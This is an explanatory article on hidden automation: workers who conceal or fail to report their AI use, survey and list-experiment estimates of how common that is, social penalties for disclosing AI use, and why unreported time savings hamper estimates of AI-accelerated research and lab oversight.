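# Hidden automation inside organizations and the visibility of AI-accelerated research work

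## What hidden automation is

Hidden automation is work done by software or AI when the people who manage or oversee that work don't know how much of it is automated or how much time this saves. The term covers both a clerk's spreadsheet macro and an AI system that runs experiments overnight, and it applies whether or not anyone is hiding the automation on purpose. In most offices, hidden automation matters for staffing, pay and trust. It also matters at companies that build AI because those companies, and the governments watching them, are trying to work out how much AI is speeding up AI development, and they cannot count time savings that nobody has told them about.

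In an invented example, a researcher at an AI lab (a company that develops advanced AI models) spends ten hours every week evaluating the newest version of a model. She runs a fixed set of tests, throws out the runs that crashed, scores the rest and writes a page of results for her team. One week she hands the job to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, in this case by writing and running code. The job now takes her two hours, which she spends mostly on checking. Her team gets the page of results on Friday as before, and she tells no one that she used an agent.

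Her manager may not know that she used AI at all. Or the manager may know that she has an agent open all day but assume she asks it about error messages, without realizing that the evaluation is now mostly automated. Or the manager may know that too, but not know that the change frees eight hours a week rather than one.

These are separate facts, and they need separate evidence. Usage logs, the automatic records of who used which AI tool, when and how much, will show whether she used AI. They may also suggest automation if the same long session appears every Thursday. Time saved is the drop in the working hours a task needs once the worker uses AI, and the logs can't show it because they don't record the ten hours she used to spend.

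People can easily mistake the use of AI for a gain in output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers work with agents, reported that agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described this running time as more than three days of research output. But an agent can run all night on a dead end, and OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures.

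Time saved also differs from research speedup, which is how many times faster a team or company reaches a given research result because of AI. On the evaluation alone, the researcher is five times as fast. If she spends the eight hours she saves on other work at her old pace, she does what used to be 48 hours of work in a 40-hour week, a speedup of 1.2. If she spends them reading novels, the speedup is 1. In that case her manager, who sees the same page every Friday, correctly believes that nothing has sped up but underestimates what the team could do if it chose.

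There are several possible reasons the manager doesn't know how much time the researcher saves. The researcher may be practicing concealment, which is deliberately keeping AI use, or the time it saves, from someone. An example would be finishing the page on Tuesday and holding it back until Friday so that it looks like a week's work. But perhaps nobody asked. If the weekly meeting covers results and never hours, the saving has no reason to come up, and simply not mentioning it is not concealment. The researcher may also be wrong about how much time she saves. She never timed the old job, so she can only compare against her memory of it, and she may forget the afternoon she loses each month to repairing the agent's scoring code. She could then honestly give her manager a number that is badly wrong.

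Each cause of hidden automation needs a largely different remedy. If workers haven't mentioned their AI use because nobody asked, a question at the weekly meeting can bring it out, but asking does little when a worker has a reason to lie. A promise that no one will lose a job over it might persuade that worker to disclose. It won't correct an honest mistake about how much AI helps, which requires someone to time the work. Workers can also overstate how much they use AI or benefit from it, which distorts the count just as silence does.

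This matters for measurement because the easiest method is to ask people. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for tracking how much of AI research AI is doing. They rate staff surveys among the most straightforward ways for a company to compare the gains in safety research with those in other research, and say that software for tracking researchers' time would take somewhat more effort to put in place. Surveys rely on self-reports of AI use or productivity, so concealment and misjudgment both make the results less accurate. Time-tracking should reduce errors from misjudgment, but it may not do much against a worker determined to look busy.

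### A practice older than chatbots

Hidden automation doesn't require a language model. In June 2017 an anonymous programmer with the username Etherable asked on The Workplace, a question-and-answer site about office life, whether it was unethical not to tell an employer about having automated the job. Quartz covered the story within days in *Is it unethical for me to not tell my employer I’ve automated*. Etherable had taken a remote programming job that turned out to be data entry. Quinn (2018) explains in *Automating Her Own Job*, a teaching case based on the post, that analysts wrote requirements into spreadsheets, and the programmer turned these into database scripts that configured an old system. After about a year Etherable had a program that did all of it. Work that had taken the previous employee around a month now took ten minutes, and Etherable worked one or two hours a week for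 a full-time wage.

Etherable actively hid the automation. The programmer told the employer every week that another part of the job was complete, and planted "a few bugs here and there" so that the scripts would pass for human work. The company saw a normal pace of work and a normal number of errors, so a manager who measured either would not have found the automation. The analysts kept spending time checking the scripts, partly for bugs the programmer had planted.

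Etherable kept the automation secret for fear that the employer would "just take the program and get rid of me," as quoted in Dice's *Is It Ethical to Automate Your Job Without Telling Anyone?* (2018). The piece discusses an article in *The Atlantic* by Brian Merchant, who talked to other programmers in the same position. One expected his employer to claim the software as its property and pay him nothing for it. Another had once unintentionally automated an entire department out of work.

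Dice gave no evidence for its view that no good company would cut an employee who showed such initiative. The usual counterexample is also weak. Quartz mentions a Reddit user who said his employer fired him after finding that he had automated all his tasks six years earlier and done no real work since. He had kept quiet all that time, so his case is little evidence of what happens to people who speak up early. Quartz also found a commenter who had automated the reports at an insurance company and had about an hour of work a week for six months. This commenter was about as idle as Etherable, but the bosses knew about the automation and were trying to find the commenter something else to do.

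These posts are anonymous and, as Dice noted, hard to verify. They show what the practice looks like but not how common it is. They also come from people who could program. *The question behind AI panic* (Trattner, 2026) begins with someone who uses AI to finish a report in an hour that once took an afternoon, and who then has to decide whether to tell the boss. That person doesn't need to know how to program or spend a year working out the pitfalls in a spreadsheet.

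### Where the information stops

In the cases so far, a worker has not told a manager about the automation. A team can also fail to tell the company's leadership, or the company can fail to tell the government and the public. The people involved have different things to gain and lose in each case.

A worker deciding whether to disclose automation is thinking about how it would affect their job. Trattner's report-writer might get better assignments or a raise by telling the boss, but the boss might also start to consider cutting the team from three people to one.

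The head of a team is thinking about a budget. Trattner runs a Norwegian research center and uses AI to work through budgets and draft meeting minutes, and observes that a later budget review can take away exactly the hours this gives back. A manager in that position may know every detail of what the staff have automated and still have good reason not to pass it upward. (A manager who wants more computing power for the team may have the opposite reason, and talk the savings up.)

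Unlike an employee who hides automation for fear of dismissal, a company has competitors, investors and regulators to consider. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, commissioned from METR, an organization that studies what AI systems can do. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI help with coding accounted for most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. According to METR, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind the estimate, saying it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Companies also have reasons to disclose automation. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may well like to hear that a company is getting faster. Chan and colleagues expect labs with strong results on tests of AI research skill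 to publish them for marketing and recruiting, and expect weak results to go unpublished.

For this reason, a finding about one level does not carry over to the next. If a job guarantee persuades factory workers to share their shortcuts, that is some evidence about office workers, weaker evidence about researchers at an AI lab, and almost no evidence about whether the lab will open its records to a regulator. Even among workers, a finding about one group may not apply to another, since a researcher whose employer sells AI agents may have more reason to boast of using one than to hide it.

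The levels affect one another, however. A company can publish only what its leadership knows, so a lab that is fully candid with its regulator may still report too low a figure because small amounts of automation, eight hours here and there, were never reported to leadership. Unlike ordinary employers, labs run the models their staff use and can log that use without asking anybody. The logs still have gaps. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents because the tools change so quickly.

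### Why the speed of AI research matters

The researcher in the example hands her evaluation to one of her own lab's models. This is internal deployment, a company's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that a company may keep a model in-house permanently. Outsiders can therefore learn what a model does for research months late, even when people inside the company are open with each other. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them, and found that governance of this practice appeared to be absent.

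Laws have since begun to cover internal deployment. Pistillo cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment, partly because the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. On some readings, that exception might exempt the use that causes most concern.

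That use is AI R&D automation, in which AI does parts of the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues divide this work into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. The ten-hour evaluation falls under the last two. If AI takes over enough of the work, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its more capable successors, which then help build theirs. Salvaggio traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion."

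Researchers disagree about how fast such a loop would run. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is already making AI research much easier but denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff. In September 2026, OpenAI said its agents were carrying out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Workers who hide or exaggerate how much time AI saves them distort the evidence on this question.

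People who plan safety work need the rate because checking takes time. Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight a lab's research needs and how much it gets the oversight gap. Agents produce more code and experiments per hour than people do, and all of it may need review, so a lab that underestimates how much of its work agents are doing will plan too little review. The gap may shrink if the researcher spends her eight saved hours checking the agent's work, but it may grow if she spends them making the next model stronger. Chan and colleagues also suspect that safety research is harder to speed up than other research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. If so, a single average for the whole lab would hide how the speedup in safety research compares with the speedup elsewhere, which is the comparison safety planners most need.

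Governments take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, so an unreported speedup leaves regulators with less time than they realize. Overestimating the speedup can also do harm by pushing a government into hasty or badly aimed rules. Some of the labs' own safety policies depend on the speed of AI progress. Pistillo quotes one that refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates," a test that works only if somebody knows the current rate. Publishing numbers does not settle what to do about them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported figures on its contributors' productivity and the role of AI in its development work, without proposing a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

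OpenAI has said that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Such a law would cover what companies disclose to outsiders, but it would not by itself reveal the eight hours that the researcher never mentioned to her manager.

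## How many workers hide their AI use

Surveys published since 2025 put the share of workers who hide their AI use anywhere from about one in ten to about six in ten. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions. Some researchers asked workers whether they had used a banned tool, others whether they had kept quiet about using AI, and others whether they had passed off AI's work as their own. A worker can do any one of these without the others. For example, a researcher who hands her weekly evaluation to an agent running on her lab's own model could truthfully deny using a banned tool, even if her manager doesn't know about the agent.

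### What the surveys asked

The most quoted figure, 57%, comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and KPMG, which sells advice on adopting AI, helped pay for it. Employees who used AI at work saw the words "At your work, how often have you…" above a list of behaviors that included "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "Presented AI-generated content as your own."

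The 57% appears to include everyone who answered anything other than "never." Counted that way, the two items come to 55% and 61%, so the 57% looks like an average of them. It can't be the share of people who had done at least one of these things, because that would be at least 61%. Without the people who answered "rarely," the figures fall to 39% and 42%. The 57% therefore includes both someone who once sent a client an email without mentioning that ChatGPT had tidied it up and someone who hides a fully automated job every day.

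Deloitte, another firm that sells advice on AI, found a much lower figure. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story, reports that almost one in ten of 25,000 UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Despite the headline, this measures rule-breaking more than secrecy, since a manager may know that the team uses a chatbot the IT department has banned, and a worker can hide the use of an approved one. The figure also covers all workers, including the 37% who had not used AI at work. Among those who had, it is roughly 15%.

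Other figures on unauthorized use are far higher. The same story cites a Microsoft report that put it at 71%, and a finding by the data security firm Cyberhaven that a third of employees reached AI through personal accounts. Cyberhaven tracks the movement of data instead of asking people, so its figure doesn't depend on honest answers. However, employees who use personal accounts aren't necessarily hiding their AI use.

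Atlassian, which makes teamwork software with built-in AI, surveyed 1,006 US knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) between April 24 and May 6, 2026. It asked how openly they share their AI use with managers and peers. Of these workers, 94% used AI, and nearly 80% said they were entirely transparent about it, though Atlassian also gives this figure as roughly three in four. That leaves a fifth to a quarter who hold something back from managers or peers. The true share may be higher, because people like to describe themselves as open.

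*Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on the annual survey by WalkMe, whose software guides employees through the other programs they use at work. The 2026 edition covered 2,037 working US adults, and the share who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5%. Fewer people may be doing this, or fewer may think of it as passing anything off. Once a whole office drafts its emails with AI, someone who sends one without comment may feel there is nothing to admit, and answer no without having changed their behavior. WalkMe's explanation, that workers are becoming "more comfortable," fits either reading.

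In most of the smaller surveys by software companies, between a third and a half of workers hide their AI use. Ivanti, which sells tools for IT departments, found that 32% of employees who use generative AI at work keep it secret from their employer, according to BetaNews' *A third of employees keep their AI use secret* (2025). The payroll company Gusto surveyed 1,000 US employees and found that 45% had used AI without telling their manager, according to Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss*.

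Slingshot, a maker of project-management software, also found a figure of 45%, and it asked people for their reasons. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that workers under 29 worried about what others would think, while older workers mostly didn't feel any need to bring it up, which isn't concealment. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes both kinds of respondent, one who doesn't "tend to tell people" about using AI for emails and another who "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools."

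Well-chosen survey answers can separate workers who would admit their AI use if asked from those who would hide it even then. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, offered three answers: no disclosure, disclosure only when a client asks, and disclosure without being asked. Badly chosen answers can make an admission impossible. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes an in-house survey at a software organization in which workers could say that they knew the AI policy and followed it, but not that they knew it and broke it. The interviewer also worked for the company, which may have made people more careful.

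Most of these sponsors sell to employers who worry about how their staff use AI. Lichtenberg points out that WalkMe sells the remedy for the gap its survey describes. These commercial interests don't bias every figure in the same direction. A firm that sells oversight benefits from evidence that workers are hiding things, while a firm that sells AI tools may prefer to show that using them is normal. Atlassian and WalkMe both described secrecy as fading.

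### Asking about other people

Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous but still warned that social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, might have made their figures too low. An employee who hides AI use from a boss may be willing to report it in an anonymous survey, where there is no risk of being fired, but some employees won't believe the survey is anonymous and others won't want to admit their AI use even to themselves.

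Researchers sometimes ask people about their peers' AI use, because someone who won't admit to using AI may still say that their friends do. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) tried this with 338 University of Chicago students in *Underreporting of AI Use*. About 60% said they used AI themselves, compared with about 90% when asked about their peers. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said that students most often reported using AI zero to one day a week themselves, while their typical estimate for others was four to five days.

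Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%. As the University of Chicago explains the argument, every student is also somebody else's peer, so the two numbers should measure the same thing and roughly agree. But that holds only if the students were estimating a percentage, and The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student on campus uses AI. If 60% of students use AI, the average student uses it, and every student could correctly answer yes. The answers about days per week don't have this problem, and they also show a wide gap.

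Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI because they notice the laptops with ChatGPT open in a lecture hall and overlook the others. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate how much their peers drink and take drugs. Higher estimates of peers' AI use are therefore not necessarily more accurate than students' reports of their own use.

To find out which explanation was better, Ling and colleagues showed the gap to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked what caused it. Most blamed shame or fear of looking unable to do the work. This is some evidence that students feel a stigma, but the respondents were guessing at other people's motives. At least one thought the gap came from students overestimating their peers' use. Imas accepts that only a record of what students do on their computers could show which explanation is right.

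Students and employees also have different reasons to misreport their AI use. A student who reports using AI may be admitting to plagiarism, while an employee may have a boss who wants everyone to use it. Imas expects that the bias could reverse in such a workplace, with people overstating their AI use.

### Hiding the answer in a count

A list experiment lets people admit to something without anyone, even the researcher, learning which of them did. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 office workers have hidden AI use from their manager. She splits them at random into two groups of 500. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I travel to work by train" and "I have worked here for more than five years," and each person reports how many are true of them, but not which ones. Their average is 1.8. The other group reads the same four statements plus a fifth, "I have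 used AI for my work and kept it from my manager." Their average is 2.3.

Chance alone decided who went into which group, so the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both. The extra 0.5 per person must come from the fifth statement:

2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, or 50%

In a group of 500, that means 250 people have hidden their AI use. The researcher can't tell which 250, because a worker who answers "three" may be counting three harmless statements.

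This works only if the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four, and if people include it honestly in their count. It also fails to protect anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the fifth one does. Researchers therefore try to include one harmless statement that nearly everyone will accept and another that nearly everyone will reject.

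Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with 1,386 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. Students who saw only the four harmless statements, about things like getting a top grade or planning to take summer courses, said that an average of 1.82 applied to them. The average was 2.06 for students who also saw a statement that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. The difference between the unrounded averages gives an estimate that 23.7% had cheated this way. When asked directly, 9.6% of the students who had seen only the harmless list said they had. Nguyen and Goto call the difference almost threefold, but it is closer to two and a half times.

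A third group saw a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT. The list gave an estimate of 21.6% and the direct question 22.5%, so there was no sign that students hid this intention. More than twice as many students admitted to planning to cheat as admitted to having done it. The university fails students for cheating and expels repeat offenders, but presumably can't do much about a plan. If workers behave similarly, they will be most reluctant to admit the kinds of AI use that could get them into trouble.

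The list method gives a noisier estimate because it also picks up random variation in how people answer the harmless items. The standard error, a measure of how much a result is likely to vary by chance, was 6.8 percentage points for the list and works out at about 1.4 for the direct question. The true share of cheaters could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%, and the gap between the two methods anywhere from almost nothing to 28 points. Smaller groups can produce impossible results. Nguyen and Goto's figures imply that about minus 10% of newly enrolled women had cheated.

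People who do paid work online are somewhat closer to employees. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave 14.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The question covered both permitted and forbidden AI use, which may be one reason people had less to hide.

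### Checking answers against records

A higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies in which researchers knew the truth about each respondent. Direct questions often produced inaccurate answers. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of those that evaded tax denied it. People were much more accurate about whether they had finished a degree. Hiding AI use from a manager is probably less shameful than evading tax but more shameful than lacking a degree, so it is hard to guess how inaccurate workers' answers are.

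Indirect questions did not reliably fix this. Bursztyn and colleagues knew of only two studies that had checked list experiments against the truth for each person, and in both the list was less accurate than asking directly. In the Ugandan study, about 18% of tax evasion admissions were false under the list method, compared with 5% under direct questions. The businesses seem to have found the task confusing. In a study of voting, people gave a plausible number without actually counting. An elaborate promise of secrecy can also make people suspicious, and it doesn't help when people would rather not admit the behavior to themselves.

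An indirect question also can't uncover behavior that people don't recognize in themselves. A 2024 survey of more than 95,000 US students estimated that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov, who led the survey, told Kapoor of UC Berkeley that the estimate was conservative because students could report cheating only if they realized their use was not allowed. Similarly, a worker who has never thought of silence about AI as hiding anything will not include a statement about hiding AI use in their count.

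Sehgal and colleagues could compare their survey with chat histories and lists of completed studies donated by a separate group of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of survey respondents were also weekly users. If those weekly users resembled the 408, at least 43% of all respondents had used AI on a study, about three times the list estimate and nearly four times the direct one.

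The comparison is rough, since people who donate their chat histories may be unusual. Many of those who said no may have been honest. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the 712,930 submissions in the records, so a worker could easily forget using it once, or not count a single question to a chatbot as help. A list experiment can't correct for forgetting, because it only protects people who are afraid to answer.

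### The range the data support

Roughly a fifth (Atlassian, 2026) to a third (Ivanti, 2025) of workers who use AI appear to keep some of that use from their employer or colleagues. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues suggests that about 55% to 60% have at some point avoided mentioning AI or presented its work as their own. Both ranges include people who merely saw no reason to mention their AI use, and both miss people who also hid it from the survey. Nobody has measured either group well enough to say which error is larger.

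Fewer workers would lie about their AI use. In Novoresume's *The AI Workplace Audit*, one in thirteen workers said they had lied to a manager who asked about it. The survey is a weak source, from a company that sells résumé-writing tools, and lying is hard to admit. Still, the figure suggests that managers might learn about much of the hidden AI use if they asked.

Workers who hide their AI use are a smaller share of all workers than of AI users. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, estimate that a mid-to-high 30s percentage of US workers used generative AI at the end of 2025. If a fifth to a third of them hid it, that is about 7% to 13% of the workforce. At the same rate, a company where nearly everyone uses AI would have close to a fifth to a third of its staff hiding it. AI labs are presumably such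 companies, but these surveys give no separate figures for lab staff.

The surveys mostly count people, but estimating research speedup requires data on hours saved. Among the 408 Prolific workers, 5% accounted for 64% of the submissions that ChatGPT had helped with. If hidden automation in offices is similarly concentrated, a few people like Etherable, the programmer with the ten-minute job, account for most of the hidden hours. A survey could then count the concealers exactly and still provide almost no information about how much time they save. Novoresume did ask about time, and 47% of workers said they had used AI to finish early and spent the rest of their paid hours on personal activities. But that figure counts someone who did so once the same as someone who did so every day for a year.

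## The reputational cost of admitting AI use

Many people who keep quiet about using AI are afraid of looking lazy or incapable. Experiments suggest that this fear is often justified, because evaluators tend to think less of someone who used AI even when the work is identical. A worker who expects this can hide their AI use or avoid AI altogether. These responses distort estimates in different ways, since hiding AI use conceals a speedup while avoiding AI prevents one.

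### Why good work becomes weaker evidence

Managers seldom watch employees work, so they infer ability and effort from what employees hand in. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, argue that AI makes this inference less reliable because a person needs less effort and ability to get the same result.

Suppose a manager is assessing 100 new researchers and believes that half of them are highly skilled. A highly skilled researcher writes a good evaluation report nine times out of ten, and a less skilled one three times out of ten. If all 100 write a report, 45 of the good ones will come from highly skilled researchers and 15 from the others. A good report therefore means a 75% chance that its author is highly skilled:

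45 / (45 + 15) = 75%

Now suppose that with AI, skilled and less skilled researchers both write a good report nine times out of ten. Each group produces 45 good reports, so the chance that a good report came from a skilled researcher falls to 50%, which is what the manager believed before reading anything. A researcher who admits to using AI drops from 75% to 50% in the manager's estimate, even though her report is just as good and the manager has nothing against AI. If the manager also suspects that less skilled people use AI more, the estimate drops further.

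Gai, Hou and Tu tested whether evaluators think less of a worker who used AI, but not of the work. They had 1,026 engineers rate the same Python code, telling some that its author had used AI and others that the author had not. According to Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, the author's average competence rating was 6.18 on an 11-point scale when the engineers believed AI had helped, compared with 6.80 when they did not. This is a modest drop of about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). Ratings of the code itself were close to 7 in both groups.

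The engineers were also told whether the author was a man or a woman, and the penalty for AI use was larger for women (0.83 points) than for men (0.41). Gai told Canadian HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that men lost nothing, but that doesn't fit the overall drop of 0.62 points, which is exactly halfway between the two figures. The harshest raters were men who had not used the AI tool themselves, and they took 1.79 points off women who had.

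Fortune (2026) reported a similar pattern with identical CVs. The woman's CV was twice as likely as the man's to raise doubts about competence, and one reviewer wrote that she "can't even write a CV herself." But Reif, Larrick and Soll found no gender difference in a later experiment covering many occupations. Gai, Hou and Tu had expected the penalty to be worst for people whose competence colleagues already question, such as women in a mostly male field. That could explain why the gender difference appeared among software engineers but not across occupations in general.

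### What workers expect and what evaluators do

That later experiment was one of four in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), which had more than 4,400 participants in all. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the first, in which 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

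In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from someone else or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than employees in either of the other groups. A general dislike of employees getting help would not explain why AI users were rated lower than those helped by another person.

In practice, however, employees usually choose between mentioning AI and saying nothing. Atlassian tested this in the spring of 2026 by showing 961 US knowledge workers the same email summarizing a business proposal. A short note from the sender mentioned AI for only some of them. Those who read about the AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the sender for a high-visibility project. Atlassian also says that they rated the sender "10x lazier," but the multiple means little without the underlying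 rates, since a rise from 1% to 10% matters much less than a rise from 5% to 50%.

The wording of the note also mattered. When the sender said that AI had saved time, 43% of evaluators would recommend the sender, compared with 51% when the sender said that AI helped to support the team and the client. Both notes did much worse than one that didn't mention AI. Evaluators therefore penalized senders most for disclosing the time saved, which a manager needs to know to estimate a speedup.

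Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), participants counted emojis in five grids for a bonus of up to £1, and some could press a button to see an AI's answer. Then 491 other people received 40p each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of people with perfect scores, at a rate of 1p for every 5p destroyed. On average, they spent about 7p to destroy 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI on every grid.

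Some players in games like this destroy money for no clear reason, so AI use may not account for the whole 36%. But the amount destroyed rose steadily with the number of grids a person had used AI on. The punishers also had no reason to care how skilled their targets were, since every target had a perfect score and would never work with them. They were probably objecting to a reward without effort, and a worker can't answer that objection by proving that she is skilled. *A Costly Co-Pilot?*, which covers four studies in three countries, likewise found that people judge AI users to have a worse moral character because they seem to have put in less effort.

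Niszczota and Grützner also compared computer-recorded AI use with self-reported use. The punishers treated people who said they had used no AI more harshly than people whose records showed none, presumably because they didn't believe them. They still punished heavy users who reported their own use, but less harshly than heavy users whose use was recorded. Niszczota and Grützner cite Schilke and Reimann (2025), among others, for the point that disclosing AI use can erode trust in both the worker and the work.

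This doesn't show whether admitting AI use is worse than hiding it and getting caught. The people with recorded use knew from the start that others would see the record, so they had hidden nothing. Someone who lies to a manager and gets caught might lose trust for the lie as well as for the AI use.

### When the evaluator can see the AI use

A worker may also respond to the penalty by using less AI. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this with 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and truck. For each image, they gave their own answer, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. An HR specialist later scored the workers, and a better score improved their chances of a second job at twice the pay.

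A third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them knew that the specialist was told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so in theory nobody had a reason to avoid good advice.

| | Reliance hidden from evaluator | Reliance visible to evaluator |
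|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance on AI was visible did not make up for the lost help. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which were no more accurate, and they didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly undid 14% of the other group's switches in the data, that group's gains from AI fell to almost the same level as those of the workers with visible reliance.

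Almog explains the behavior with a simple model. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in her own answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. If the evaluator sees only accuracy, she should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the evaluator also penalizes reliance on AI, she should switch only when

*p* ≤ *κ* − *λ*

where *λ* is the penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and *λ* is 0.2. A worker who is 70% sure of her own answer will then keep it, because 0.70 is more than 0.65, even though switching would make her more accurate.

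The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from people like themselves. Almog later asked 93 of them to score other workers' records, and paid them more if the people they scored highly did well in the second job. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Some of this penalty may be sensible inference rather than prejudice, because if two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched more often probably got fewer images right alone.

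Workers underused the AI mostly for reasons other than visibility, such as overconfidence. The AI alone was right 85% of the time, and no worker was more accurate than that without its help. Workers whose reliance was hidden were still 5.9 points less accurate than the AI, and making reliance visible widened that gap by 2.7 points.

To learn what workers thought AI use would reveal about them, Almog also let each choose one strength for the firm to emphasize in public feedback. When the feedback would also mention AI reliance, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment rose from 11.9% to 25.8%, though effort was still the most popular choice. Almog had told these workers that heavy reliance might concern future employers, which may have exaggerated the shift. Still, the result suggests that workers worry about seeming unable to disagree with a machine, as well as about seeming lazy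 or unskilled.

### Where the penalty shrinks

Evaluators who use AI are usually more forgiving of others who do. In the third experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,718 people played hiring managers, chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, and earned more if their candidate did well at a task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who frequently used AI leaned toward the daily users. In the code study, engineers who had never used the company's AI tool rated an author who used AI 0.90 points lower, while engineers who had used the tool did not detectably penalize the author.

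Almog's evaluators had all worked with the AI and still marked others down for relying on it. They may have been less forgiving than the AI users in the other two studies because they used AI as part of the job, whereas those users had mostly chosen to use it. People who already approve of AI are more likely to take it up. If that is why AI users are more forgiving, a company can't remove the penalty just by making its managers use AI.

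The penalty also depends on the task. In the fourth experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people assessed candidates for either a manual job, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalized emails. For the digital job the penalty disappeared, and AI users even seemed slightly better suited. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, from the University of Kent, describes research in which people criticized AI use for writing code or organizing schedules far less than AI use for social tasks. But a suitable task does not always remove the penalty. Gai, Hou and Tu still found one for code, which is a natural use for AI. The task in Almog's study also suited AI, which sorted images better than any of the workers did.

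A team's attitude to AI seems to matter too. Atlassian asked its evaluators to rate their team's norms on a scale from "prohibited" to "celebrated." Among those who chose "celebrated," the laziness penalty almost vanished, and they rated AI users as more efficient than people who didn't mention AI. Atlassian concludes that "culture is the real fix." But it did not assign anyone to a team, so this is only a correlation. Companies that celebrate AI may hire people who like it, or may do work that suits it. Atlassian also sells AI tools, so it benefits if employers celebrate AI.

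Official encouragement may not do much by itself. The company in the code study had installed its AI tool on every work device and promoted it for a year, but engineers who didn't use the tool still penalized those who did. The number of colleagues who use AI may matter more. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that AI use becomes a weaker clue about a worker as it becomes standard practice. In the earlier example, a manager who assumes that every report involved AI already puts each author at 50%, so an admission tells the manager nothing new.

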